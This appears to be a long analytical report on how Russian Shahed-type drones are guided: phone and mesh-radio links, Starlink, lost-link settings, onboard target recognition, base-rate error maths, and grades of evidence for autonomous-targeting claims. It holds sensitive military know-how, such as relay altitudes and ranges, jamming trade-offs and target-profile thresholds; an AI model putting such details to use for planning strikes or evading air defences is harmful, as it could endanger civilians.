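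Hinz concluded in January 2026 that there was no evidence of sustained live control of Geran-2s over phone networks. A stable, fast connection would be hard to maintain as a drone crossed a country, and Ukraine could interfere with it. Leaked documents from Alabuga, the main Russian factory, suggest only that by 2024 Russia was exploring how to send still images over mobile data.

Later evidence doesn't overturn his conclusion. Stezhensky's *Russia upgrades Shahed strikes with live guidance from inside its own territory* reports that Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force spokesperson, said in April 2026 that Russia had repeatedly tried to use such channels. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ihnat also found their effectiveness hard to assess. An expert told the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya that Russia had tried both video and control this way, then changed course because Ukraine could track and block the modems.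 Russia may well have briefly controlled drones over a phone network, but none of these accounts documents a strike that depended on it.

#### Mesh radios

Russia found a better solution in mesh radios, which forward each other's signals, so data can take another path if one radio fails. Russia first put them on the Gerbera, a cheap decoy drone. By mid-2025, Geran-2s carried the same Chinese-made modems along with thermal cameras.

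The Earth's curvature limits the range of a direct radio link between a drone and the ground. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. A drone at 2,200 metres therefore has a horizon of about 190 kilometres, and a 50-metre mast on the ground adds nearly 30. The total matches the maximum of 220 kilometres that Beskrestnov gave in April 2026, as reported in *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (Levytska, 2026). At 100 metres the drone's own horizon shrinks to about 40 kilometres, so a drone that descends to attack needs another one above it to relay the signal.

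On the night of 19–20 April 2026, a jet-powered Shahed struck Beskrestnov's house and wounded him. He said two drones at 2,200 metres had relayed commands to two others that came down to attack. He also said Russia rarely uses more than two or three relays, because each one slows the connection and adds delay.

By September 2026, operators could keep a stable connection with a drone up to 150–175 kilometres from the farthest ground station, about twice the 2025 range, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026), a summary of work by the Kyiv analysts KI Insights. New radio towers near the front and along the borders, including the border with Belarus, accounted for much of the increase.

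Mesh control also makes jamming satellite navigation less effective, because a pilot can steer by video. Ukraine therefore has to disrupt the control link itself. Its electronic warfare cannot yet do this reliably, according to Herts (2026) in *Дрони стають мережею*, an abridged Ukrainian translation of a report by the British consultancy Calibre Defence.

#### Starlink

Russia has also tried Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainian media reported a terminal on a downed Geran in September 2024, but this seems to have been a one-off experiment. According to DroneXL (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates a more systematic effort to the winter of 2025–26, first on the smaller Molniya drone and then on Shaheds. In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals that Russian forces were using.

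Geran-2s had mesh radios more than six months before Russia lost Starlink, which contradicts Herts's description of mesh control as a response to that loss. Losing Starlink probably did give Russia a reason to use more of the radios. The Chinese mesh modems cost $2,000 to $12,000, while a Starlink terminal suitable for a drone costs a little over $400.

Pilots are also scarce. Beskrestnov counted about 40 in the Alabuga group working on mesh control, while Russia's large attacks involve hundreds of drones. Even if other units have pilots, most drones in such an attack probably fly without one. Ihnat said in April that most still follow a programmed route.

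### Which strikes needed an operator?

A deliberate hit on a moving target suggests that an operator or a sensor tracked it, because stored coordinates can't follow a moving target. If video from a drone's own camera survives the drone's destruction, the drone must have transmitted it before impact. This proves that the drone had a video link, but not that anyone sent commands back.

Hinz cites three cases from December 2025, and none of them is conclusive by itself.

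On 12 December a drone hit the Turkish-owned cargo ship Cenk T. The War Zone's *Russian Retaliation Strike Raises Stakes In Black Sea Shipping War* (2025) reports that video showed a Shahed, although early reports blamed a ballistic missile. Hinz identifies the drone as a camera-equipped Geran-2. The ship was docked at Chornomorsk at the time, according to Shippax's *Russian missile strike hits CENK T* (2025), so coordinates for the berth, loaded shortly before launch, could have produced the same result. The evidence that an operator controlled the drone is therefore weak to moderate, and rests mainly on its identification as a camera-equipped model.

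The Korosten case is weaker evidence of operator control because its details are uncertain. Hinz writes that a Geran-2 "reportedly" struck a moving train there, about 80 kilometres from Belarus, on 22–23 December. *Train derailed in Zhytomyr Oblast, reportedly after being hit by Russian drone* (Tunik-Fryz, 2025) reports that Ukraine's rail operator said early on 22 December that a Shahed had "likely" attacked a goods train. The locomotive of a passenger train on the next track also derailed after an emergency stop. The cause was still under investigation when UNN published *Freight train derailed near Korosten*. An operator could plausibly have steered the drone into the train, but the drone could also have been aimed at the track and hit it as the train arrived. Neither news report mentions a camera, an antenna or a recording.

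Later that day Russia struck emergency crews at a damaged infrastructure site in the same district, without casualties, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *In Zhytomyr region, Russia strikes at the site of accident response* (2025). A newly launched drone with fresh coordinates would explain this strike just as well as live control would.

On 25 December a Russian Telegram channel published undated footage, apparently from Geran-2 cameras, of strikes on energy infrastructure in the Chernihiv region. Two of the strikes, near Pryluky, were about 140 kilometres from the nearest Russian or Belarusian border. The footage is good evidence that a video link worked at that distance. Live control down to the target would probably have needed a relay, because a drone 140 kilometres from a 50-metre mast loses direct radio contact below about 700 metres. The footage is weaker evidence that operators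 chose the targets in flight, since energy infrastructure doesn't move and planners may have picked them before launch.

Other strikes are better evidence for operator control. The table draws on RBC-Ukraine, UNITED24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt*, Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks UAE-Owned Ship in Black Sea With Drone*, Maritime Professional's *Ukraine Says Russian Drone Attack Hit Civilian Vessel* (2025) and Moroziuk's *Very difficult to defeat* (2026). The two shipping reports appear to describe the same attack.

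| Date | Target | Evidence of an operator | Could stored coordinates explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage from early October 2025 | A moving train in the Chernihiv region | Russian night-camera video; the first drone hit the locomotive, and others then hit the stopped wagons | Very unlikely |
| Footage released 2 December 2025 | The vehicle of a Ukrainian air defence team | Video that appears to show an operator steering the drone onto the moving vehicle | Very unlikely |
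| 13 December 2025 | The merchant ship Viva, in the open sea | The crew recovered a Shahed-type engine; Militarnyi inferred a camera because the ship was under way | Unlikely |
| Footage released 29 September 2026 | The Inkom business centre in Kyiv | Video transmitted from the attacking drone; Beskrestnov says a second drone circled above as a relay | Yes, for the location |

Both sides have published evidence of the train attacks. Russia released footage, and Beskrestnov published pictures of a Shahed that had attacked a train. The drone had a camera in front and an antenna on its tail. He said its operator had made several passes to find the best angle, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Modified Shahed-136s To Strike Dynamic Targets Near The Front*. Ihnat said in April 2026 that operators had repeatedly guided Shaheds and Gerberas at cars and mobile air defence teams. Together,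 this evidence makes it very likely that Russia has used Geran-2s under live control against moving targets since 2025.

The frequency of such strikes is less certain. In October 2025, Beskrestnov called the use of live-controlled Shaheds against moving targets "very limited", as quoted in T4P's *The Goal — Collapse*. Almost a year later, KI Insights still found that Russia used mesh-controlled drones mainly against stationary targets, such as railway and fuel facilities, where a slow video feed matters less. In many of these strikes, the operator may only have improved the drone's aim at a target that someone else had chosen before launch.

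### The American LUCAS

The United States has taken a different approach with LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed-136. Hinz reports that it carries a Starlink Mini terminal, which gives it a high-capacity link at effectively unlimited range. Because the satellites are overhead, the drone can stay connected at low altitude without a chain of other drones to relay the signal. In principle, an operator could watch live video and change the target almost until impact.

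CSIS records the LUCAS's combat debut in Operation Epic Fury in 2026 but describes no strike in which an operator redirected one. A LUCAS can also fly to stored coordinates and use its link only to report its position, or not use it at all. The terminal makes arrangement 3 possible, but its presence doesn't show which arrangement US forces used.

The satellite link also depends on a company, SpaceX, which has shown with the Russian terminals that it can cut users off. An American force, unlike the Russians, would be using authorised equipment, but its operators would still lose control of a drone in flight if the service failed.

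### When the link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. It can continue to its stored target, as in arrangement 1. It can abort, for example by leaving the area or coming down somewhere empty. Or it can use its own sensor to follow an object the operator has already picked, as in arrangement 4, or, with suitable software, to search for one itself.

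Suppose the operator in the warehouse example sees the repair crew two minutes before impact and orders the drone away, but jamming blocks the command. A drone set to continue after losing contact would hit the yard against the operator's decision, while one with the same camera, radio and operator but set to abort would spare the crew. The label "human in the loop" could fit either drone, but only the second guarantees that a person is still in control at the end, because its strike goes ahead only while someone can confirm it.

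Loss of contact is also fairly ordinary. A drone without a relay drops below the radio horizon as it descends, just when the operator's view of the target is best. On such flights, the lost-link setting determines what the drone does at the end of a normal attack, as well as in a rare malfunction.

Setting a drone to abort when it loses contact is safer, but it lets a defender save a target by jamming the link. An attacker who expects jamming will therefore prefer a drone that continues its attack. If a defender jams that drone, the only person who could have called off the attack may lose contact with it.

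Public reporting doesn't establish which setting Russia uses on its camera-equipped Geran-2s. The drones still have satellite and inertial navigation, so Russia could easily set them to continue to stored coordinates. It could also set them to dive at once, which may explain the behaviour of diverted drones over Kyiv.

*Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* (Aris, 2026) gives the clearest account of a drone that needs no link at the end of its flight. It reports that the operator of a variant called the "Geran Seeker" locks on to a target, such as a locomotive, from about a kilometre away, and the drone then steers itself in without further input. At 180 kilometres per hour, the last kilometre takes 20 seconds. A person has still chosen the specific target, but jamming in those 20 seconds won't protect it. The operator also can't redirect the drone if the locomotive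 turns out to be pulling a passenger train, unless the drone still accepts commands after lock-on.

### Do links make strikes more discriminate?

Being able to redirect a drone in flight could reduce harm to civilians. An operator with live video can notice civilians, choose an empty part of a site, or break off the attack. Manual control can also keep a drone on course when false satellite signals would otherwise send it into a village. And a commander who learns in time that a target is civilian can cancel the attack, as the law requires.

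A link to an operator improves accuracy whether the target is military or civilian. Discrimination, in the legal sense, means telling military targets from civilian ones and attacking only the military ones. A strike that hits the cab of a civilian locomotive on the first attempt is accurate but still indiscriminate or worse.

Attacks on railways give little support to the hopeful view. Russia's defence ministry described the train in the October 2025 footage as a military one carrying armoured vehicles and fuel. Ukrainian officials said it carried sand, timber and grain, according to Defence Blog's *Shahed drones with cameras target moving train in Ukraine*. The footage alone doesn't settle the dispute, and the train could have been a lawful target if it carried military supplies. In the same month Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, published video of a strike on a locomotive that was pulling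 no cargo. Oleksandr Pertsovskyi, who heads Ukraine's railways, told Reuters that Russia once had too few drones to hunt single locomotives but now has enough. The larger supply of drones matters as well as live control, but without live control most of those locomotives would have been safe while they kept moving.

Operators of small, short-range first-person-view drones nearly always see what they are about to hit. But the Institute for the Study of War found that Russia used these drones against mainly civilian targets in areas just behind the front, and it considers the harm intentional.

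Live control can also serve the narrower purpose of hitting a moving target. In December 2025, Ukraine's Special Operations Forces said their FP-2 drones had hit a moving train carrying fuel for Russian troops in Crimea, according to UNITED24 Media (2025). If their description of the cargo is right, this ability let them attack military supplies in transit.

No one can yet measure the overall effect, because armies publish their hits but rarely the attacks they call off. If an operator spared a bus, the public would probably never know. The available cases show that Russia has used links to reach targets that a stored route could never have hit, including civilian ships and probably civilian trains. These cases include no comparable evidence that Russian operators used the links to spare civilians.

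Video may still help investigators establish intent after the strike. If an operator has flown the drone around a train several times with a working camera, it is much harder to argue that nobody knew what the target was.

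## How can a drone choose a target by itself?

When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone can still fly to stored coordinates, but it can't hunt for a truck unless its own software can find one. The War Zone essay *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* explains that a drone that picks its own target could search for vehicles hundreds of miles behind the front, because it needs no relay and transmits nothing that a defender could detect or jam. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN, similarly argues that without Starlink or a mesh network, Russia's long-range drones can attack only places whose coordinates planners already know.

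Press reports often call this "AI guidance", but they use the same phrase for two functions in which the drone chooses nothing.

### Three uses for the same camera

A drone can navigate by comparing camera images of the ground below with stored images, but this does not change its stored target. The American Tomahawk cruise missile had such a system, called DSMAC, in the 1980s. The Russian Kh-101 missile carries a similar one, which according to Molfar and AIN weighs about 20 kilograms and runs on an Intel 386 processor. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work, and Molfar and AIN report that Russia uses a module of this kind on the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the small Molniya drone.

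Some cruise missiles also use image matching to aim at a target that people chose before launch. The ones TWZ describes can steer for a chosen point on the target and abort if the match is too poor. The essay suggests that such missiles have avoided most of the criticism aimed at autonomous weapons because they are limited to one target or a few alternatives.

A drone with the same kind of camera can follow an object that a person has picked, as in arrangement 4. The software finds that object in each new image and steers towards it, even if a hill blocks the radio signal. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, works this way.

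Lorenz Meier, head of the drone software company Auterion, said that drones with its guidance hit their targets every time in initial deployments in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for manually flown drones that lost their link to jamming, according to the technology news site The Decoder. He didn't expect the figure to stay so high. It measures how reliably a drone reaches an object that someone has marked, not how well software picks the object.

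In arrangement 5, the software searches the camera's images for objects that fit a target profile and picks one to attack, without a person marking it first.

| Function | What the software compares the picture with | What it produces | Who picks the individual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map matching | Stored images of the ground | The drone's position | A person, before launch |
| Following | An object that a person has marked | A direction to that object | A person, at lock-on |
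| Searching | A target profile | A set of candidates and a choice among them | The software |

The same camera and computer can serve for navigation, following a target and identifying one. According to The Decoder, drones with Auterion's onboard computer can pursue a previously marked tank after jamming starts, and can also identify targets visually. Molfar and AIN report that navigation and following run on similar cheap computers, while detecting and classifying objects takes a more expensive module that is still sold on the civilian market. A powerful computer in the wreckage therefore shows what the drone could have done, but its builders may have installed it only for navigation.

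Software is better evidence. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer with readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of a Molniya. But recognition code can also be used in a drone that highlights possible targets on a screen and waits for an operator to approve one. Molfar and AIN say that removing this approval is the only step left to full autonomy and requires no new hardware or software. Two physically identical drones could therefore differ in whether they need a person's approval to attack. To tell them apart, investigators would need the settings used during the flight or a record of what the drone and its operator did.

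### From a picture to a strike

Onboard target selection involves several steps. Suppose a force sends a drone to look for mobile missile launchers in a rural district.

The drone first collects images with its camera as it flies. It can't target anything the camera misses, such as a launcher under a net or behind trees.

Next, the software classifies each object it has sensed. It may label an object a launcher, a lorry or a tractor, depending on which training examples the object most resembles. This resemblance does not show who is using a vehicle now. An old army lorry keeps the same shape if civilians take it over to move furniture.

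The software also scores each object by how well it fits the profile, and the drone may attack only if the score reaches a set threshold. TWZ points out that users with different moral and tactical priorities could set this threshold very differently on the same drone. An army fighting for survival might set it low to get as many attacks as possible, while one under pressure to protect civilians might set it high. The chance that an object is a launcher also depends on how many launchers and similar objects are in the district, so a score of 90 out of 100 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance.

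If several objects pass the threshold, the drone needs a rule for choosing among them. It might take the nearest, the one with the highest score, or the type planners ranked as most valuable. TWZ suggests a drone could also favour moving vehicles, since a stationary one may already be a wreck. Some anti-ship missiles choose among several types of target by rules set before launch, although they are large and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each.

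Finally, limits on area and time determine where the drone searches and when it stops. If it finds nothing, it might fly home, attack a stored secondary target or destroy itself. Bode and Watts want states to control both limits for these weapons. The limits can matter as much as the quality of the recognition software, because the same program is far less dangerous to civilians over a closed military training ground than over a market town, and the planners' knowledge of the area becomes more outdated as the search goes on.

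People may decide much about such an attack, including the types of target, the threshold, the ranking and the boundaries. But they decide all of this in general terms, before the drone has sensed any object it might hit. The software then applies those decisions to a particular vehicle without anyone having judged whether that vehicle is a proper target.

### The Harpy, an older precedent

Software that selects targets is older than modern image recognition. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals and has been in service since the 1990s, can attack a radar whose position was unknown at launch. Bode and Watts note that many people regard it as an autonomous weapon for this reason.

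The newer Harop also shows that a weapon's equipment is a poor guide to how it chooses a target. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists it with both a camera and a passive radar seeker, which homes in on signals that the target emits. The Harop's operator picks the target by video.

TWZ calls radar homing far less flexible than a visual search because it works only against things that transmit. That limitation also narrows the target profile. An air defence radar sends out pulses with measurable features, such as frequency and timing, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. The signal comes from the equipment that makes the radar a military target, and the crew can stop it by switching the radar off.

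A vehicle's appearance is a much looser profile. An army lorry looks different from the side and from above, in snow and in summer, and with or without a load. A profile loose enough to fit all those views will also fit many civilian lorries, some of which came from the same factory, and their drivers can't remove the resemblance.

Buildings are harder still. A drone can recognise a particular building by matching its camera image to a stored picture, but it can't reliably tell from the outside what the building is used for. A school that an army has turned into a headquarters may still look like a school, and an ordinary warehouse may look like one full of ammunition. Oil tanks and substations are easier to recognise, but their appearance doesn't show whom they supply.

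A drone with a narrow target profile can still strike the wrong radar or harm civilians. Ships, airports and weather services also use radar, and a badly chosen set of frequencies could include theirs. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air defence systems, so a signal may identify the type of radar without showing which side owns it. A radar seeker also can't detect civilians sheltering next to the antenna.

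### A Swedish drone ranks its targets

In January 2026, a small drone searched a snowy test range in Sweden. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechRadar report, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it.

The drone was ALMA, a loitering munition concept from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. The name stands for Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up*. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, whose *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes a model that distinguishes several types of target during an autonomous search, and further software that selects among them according to the mission's requirements. The demonstration therefore combined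 every step from sensing to choosing a target on one small aircraft.

People defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start it. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never had to use it, an arrangement usually described as having a human on the loop. The software didn't need the connection to select the vehicle, so the same drone could in principle have completed the attack with the human out of the loop.

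The trial is a clear case of arrangement 5 on both measures used here to compare arrangements. People made their last decision about the target when they started the search, and that decision described types of object and their relative value within set limits. The pilot could have made a later decision by stepping in, but did not.

One successful run on a test range is good evidence that the technology works, but it shows little about how often the drone makes errors. Measuring that would take many runs among objects the drone should leave alone, such as tractors, buses and civilian excavators, and a Swedish firing range in January has few of them. BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the hit in its own press release about the three-day event, so the public account comes largely from Scaleout and the press.

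### How accurate software can mostly hit the wrong things

The number of similar objects in an area can matter more than the software's accuracy. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose an area contains 5 real targets and 500 objects that look similar. The software accepts 95 per cent of the real targets and only 2 per cent of the others. On average it will accept:

- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real targets
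- 500 × 0.02 = 10 other objects

Of the 14.75 accepted objects, 10 are wrong, so a drone that encounters the objects in random order and attacks the first one it accepts will attack the wrong thing about two thirds of the time.

The software is still right about 98 per cent of the objects, because it also correctly rejects 490 of the 500 similar ones. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy for a drone that usually attacks the wrong object. This is possible because similar objects outnumber real targets by a hundred to one, so even a low error rate produces more false targets than real ones.

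The general formula for the share of accepted objects that are wrong is

wrong share = (N × f) / (N × f + T × h)

where T is the number of real targets, h the share of them that the software accepts, N the number of similar objects, and f the share of those that it accepts. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Invented case | Real targets accepted | Other objects accepted | Share wrong |
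|---|---|---|---|
| Original area: 5 targets, 500 similar objects | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| Smaller area that keeps all 5 targets but only 50 similar objects | 4.75 | 1 | 17% |
| Smaller area drawn at random, with a tenth of both | 0.475 | 1 | 68% |
| Rarer profile: 5 targets, 20 similar objects | 4.75 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold: accepts 70% of targets and 0.5% of others | 3.5 | 2.5 | 42% |
| The targets have left: 0 targets, 500 similar objects | 0 | 10 | 100% |

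A smaller search area reduces the share of errors only if planners know roughly where the targets are. If they choose the area at random, the number of targets in it falls in proportion to the number of similar objects, and the share of errors doesn't change. A rarer target profile, such as a particular radar signal, helps because fewer other objects fit it. A stricter matching threshold also reduces errors, but the drone then misses more real targets, which gives an attacker a reason to relax it.

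The last row is the most worrying case. If the launchers drove away before the drone arrived, any object it accepts is the wrong one, however good the software is. With old intelligence, a drone in arrangement 1 dives on an empty field, while a searching drone keeps looking and may find something else to attack.

The example omits some practical factors. A drone that surveys the whole area before attacking the highest-scoring object should do better than one that attacks the first object it accepts, provided that real targets usually score higher than other objects. Errors may also cluster. If one model of civilian lorry closely resembles a launcher, the software may accept nearly every lorry of that model, and every drone running it will make the same mistake.

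### Does mass production make errors tolerable?

Molfar and AIN argue that autonomous drones are so cheap and numerous that an attacker can do without human control. They write that even if the algorithms had a 25 per cent error, the number of drones would completely cancel out this drawback. The figure is hypothetical, and they don't define the error, although the strength of their argument depends heavily on what it means.

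Suppose it means that a quarter of all strikes hit the wrong object. An attacker who wants 75 correct hits then needs 100 strikes, a third more than with perfect software. At $20,000 to $50,000 per Shahed-136, the extra 25 drones cost $500,000 to $1.25 million. A country that launches hundreds of drones in a night can afford this, so on this reading the argument works from the attacker's point of view.

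It also works if the error means that the software misses a quarter of the real targets. Some drones would then find nothing, and the attacker would have to send more.

Large numbers of drones can compensate for a modest share of wasted strikes, but not for software that accepts a quarter of all similar objects. In the invented area above, such software would accept 125 wrong objects along with 4.75 real targets. The attacker would need about 27 strikes for each correct hit, at a cost of roughly $550,000 to $1.4 million. At that price, the drones would lose much of their advantage over the expensive missiles that TWZ describes.

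The attacker could also pay for human control. Chinese mesh modems for 75 drones would cost between $150,000 and $900,000, which is in the same range as the cost of the 25 extra drones. Finding enough pilots and keeping the link working through jamming are harder problems, and they probably give Russia a stronger reason to remove the operator than the price of the equipment does.

Even on the reading that favours it, Molfar and AIN's argument covers only the attacker's costs. It treats a wrong strike as a wasted drone, worth perhaps $35,000, like one that crashes in a field. But an object that software mistakes for a target is likely to be a vehicle or building that resembles one, and there may well be people inside who could be killed.

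Failures unrelated to target recognition can also harm bystanders. In the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, the Molniya crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station, and its debris killed the three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

Mass production makes this worse because harm depends on the number of wrong strikes as well as their share. If a quarter of 100 strikes go wrong, 25 hit the wrong object. If better software cuts the share to a tenth but the attacker now makes 1,000 strikes, 100 hit the wrong object, four times as many as before.

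TWZ reasonably counters that human operators also make terrible mistakes and may be even less reliable than software. A proper comparison would need error rates for operators and software working among the same objects, with the same picture quality. It would also have to count deliberate attacks on civilians, which better recognition can't prevent if the people who write the target profile include civilian targets.

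Commanders have a selfish reason to demand accuracy near the front, where a drone that confuses two types of armoured vehicle may destroy one of their own. That reason is much weaker 500 kilometres inside enemy territory, where nearly everyone a long-range drone could hit by mistake is on the other side.

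## Have long-range attack drones chosen their own targets in combat?

No public evidence proves that a long-range one-way attack drone has chosen its own target in combat. The closest case involves a Russian Molniya, a small drone with a much shorter range, which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Officials, manufacturers and journalists have made stronger claims, but several of these are about navigation or about following a target that an operator had picked.

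### Four grades of evidence

There is no official scale for judging such claims, but the evidence behind them falls into four grades, from weakest to strongest.

1. A maker, an official or some other interested person states that the drone can choose targets.
2. Investigators find a computer in the wreckage that is powerful enough to recognise objects.
3. Investigators read the software and find that it can recognise certain kinds of target.
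4. Evidence from a particular flight shows that the software picked the object the drone attacked, and that no person had picked or approved it.

The value of a grade 1 claim depends on who makes it. A manufacturer wants customers. Ukrainian officials want foreign weapons and tighter controls on the electronics that reach Russia, and reports of a frightening new drone help with both. The people who run Russian military channels like to make Russian weapons look sophisticated. Any of these sources can still be right, and they often know things that nobody else does, so their claims are worth checking against other evidence rather than dismissing.

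Grades 2 and 3 show only what a drone could do, because the computer may be used for navigation and the code may only highlight objects for an operator.

Grade 4 evidence would probably have to include data from the drone itself. A log might record when the software detected an object, how it labelled the object and when the drone began to steer towards it, and the settings might show that nobody had to approve the attack. A successful strike tends to destroy both the log and the settings. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones with little or no data link may also leave no operator logs or video. The lack of grade 4 evidence is therefore only weak evidence that no drone has chosen its own target in combat.

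To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators have to rule out stored coordinates as well as a human operator. A basic Geran-2 flies to stored coordinates without anyone steering it.

### The MS001 and the warning of June 2026

In June 2025 Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, described a new Shahed-type drone that he called the MS001. He wrote that it carried a thermal camera, a radio modem and an Nvidia Jetson, which is a small computer made for robots and image recognition. He also wrote that the drone could see, analyse, decide and strike without outside commands.

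The evidence that the drone carried a Jetson computer is grade 2, while the claim that it chose its own targets is grade 1 and seems to be inferred from the parts. A simpler explanation is that the camera and radio modem let an operator fly the drone by video. Russia was fitting both to Geran-2s by mid-2025. The Jetson could have assisted that operator, and a list of components can't show whether it also chose targets.

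A Ukrainian warning a year later makes the strongest reading of the MS001 less likely. In late June 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist then advising Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote about the next step for Shahed-type drones. *Bước tiến hóa của UAV Nga* (Huỳnh, 2026) reports his view that every type of strike drone would certainly soon rank targets, select one and decide to attack it. He said Russia already had cameras and software that could identify and highlight targets, but automatic selection was only in its first combat trials.

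tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* (2026) also presented this as something that would happen soon. If the MS001 had been choosing its own targets in 2025, Beskrestnov would hardly have described the ability as new a year later.

Beskrestnov advises one side in the war and has a strong incentive to raise alarm, but he distinguished what Russia had from what he expected it to have, which makes his account more credible. He added that using software to steer a fixed-wing drone such as the Geran onto a target is harder than steering other types, but technically feasible, and that both countries had already put the technology on drones.

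### Susanin on the Geran-4 and Geran-5

Much of the alarm in autumn 2026 concerned Susanin, an optical module on two newer, jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Evidence that the module exists improved quickly. On 27 September, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, cited Russian military channels in reporting that a modified Geran-5 carried it. A day later, the claim still came only from a monitoring channel on the Ukrainian side, and officials had not confirmed it, according to *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026).

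By 5 October, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had described the module in an updated Geran-4 with a range of about 450 kilometres, according to UNN's *ГУР раскрыло детали новой модификации российских "Герань-4"*. The agency later published the specifications of the K5-K, a Geran-5 variant it had examined.

Russian and Ukrainian sources agree that Susanin is a navigation aid. Rossiyskaya Gazeta described a system that compares the ground below with a map loaded before the flight. In NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, also described terrain navigation. These accounts are probably right, because Russia would gain prestige, and Ukraine sympathy, from a Geran that hunts for its own targets.

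*Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) is the fullest technical assessment. A downward-facing camera photographs the ground at planned checkpoints, and the drone's computer looks for a match among its stored images. If it finds one, the drone corrects its estimated position. Otherwise, the drone continues on inertial navigation and tries again at the next checkpoint. When satellite navigation works, it narrows down which stored images the computer has to search.

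Planners prepare the system for each landscape. It looks for straight lines and sharp contrasts over cities, and for roads, power lines and riverbeds over plains. Water, steppe and desert have so few features that planners schedule corrections only at their edges, or not at all. The system also works less well in fog, heavy rain and darkness, and new buildings or a flood can make its stored images out of date.

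None of this involves a target profile. The drone makes a last correction just before impact, but it is still heading for a place that planners chose. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres. Kryzhanivska gives bridges, warehouses and communications facilities as typical targets. A Geran with Susanin belongs to arrangement 1 and resists jamming better than its predecessors.

The computer in the K5-K supports this reading. Ukrainian investigators found a Coke Pi, a Chinese board in the cheap class that Molfar and AIN associate with navigation and following. Such a board can run a simple recognition program, though more slowly, so the Coke Pi doesn't rule out target selection, but it means the examined K5-K provides no grade 2 evidence of target selection.

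Later reports also concern navigation. In October Beskrestnov warned that Ukraine might have to dim its lights, starting along roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Dark roads would hide landmarks from a navigation camera. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, recalled that warning on 2 December and reported that Russia was studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. The updated Geran-4 already carries a magnetometer, which may be part of that research or may simply serve as a compass.

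#### How navigation turns into "finding its own target"

On 29 September the Russian news site vg-news.ru ran a headline about a new smart Geran that finds and hits targets by itself. The text underneath describes Susanin and its stored images, and says the drone can find and hit its target after losing contact with its operator. That is true in the sense that a basic Geran-2 can do it too. The writer seems to have used "find" to mean reaching a known place, but most readers would take it to mean searching for an unknown one.

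Molfar and AIN are far more careful, but their study has a similar problem. Its subtitle refers in the present tense to how new Russian jet drones and cruise missiles search for and choose targets, but the introduction describes weapons that *will* do so, and the account of Susanin covers visual navigation. The study also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can already choose what to attack. Those reports are grade 1 evidence unless the agency supports them with something it found.

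On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module in a new long-range Russian weapon, the S-71M Monokhrom, which is a cruise missile rather than a drone. According to The Insider, the markings date the module to March 2025. This is grade 2 evidence, and the agency suggested only that the module might point to the use of AI.

The name "Geran-4 Seeker" causes more confusion. *Geran-4 Seeker* (Χατζημιχάλης, 2026), an article on the Greek defence site Onalert, describes the upgrade as providing autonomous targeting and detecting threats in the last phase of flight. But in Aris's account of the "Geran Seeker", an operator picks the target. If both sources describe the same equipment, the drone belongs to arrangement 4, and "autonomous targeting" loosely means following a target that the operator has picked.

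The K5-K shares much of the Seeker's electronics, including what Kryzhanivska lists as a tracker and a mesh modem. "Tracker" could mean a device that follows an object in the camera image or one that reports the drone's own position. The modem suggests that Russia still wants to be able to communicate with the drone in flight.

A Geran could also fit arrangement 5 without image recognition, by homing on radar signals as the Harpy does. No such Geran seems to have been documented, although Russian forces have spent years looking for Ukrainian radars and would have an obvious use for one.

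### Smaller drones, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for smaller Russian drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, which Russia was using in the Sumy region, could search for and select its own targets. The agency had taken the drone apart and found a Jetson Orin computer inside. The evidence for the V2U is therefore about as strong as that for the MS001. Both have an official claim and a suitable computer, although the V2U claim came from the agency that had examined the drone.

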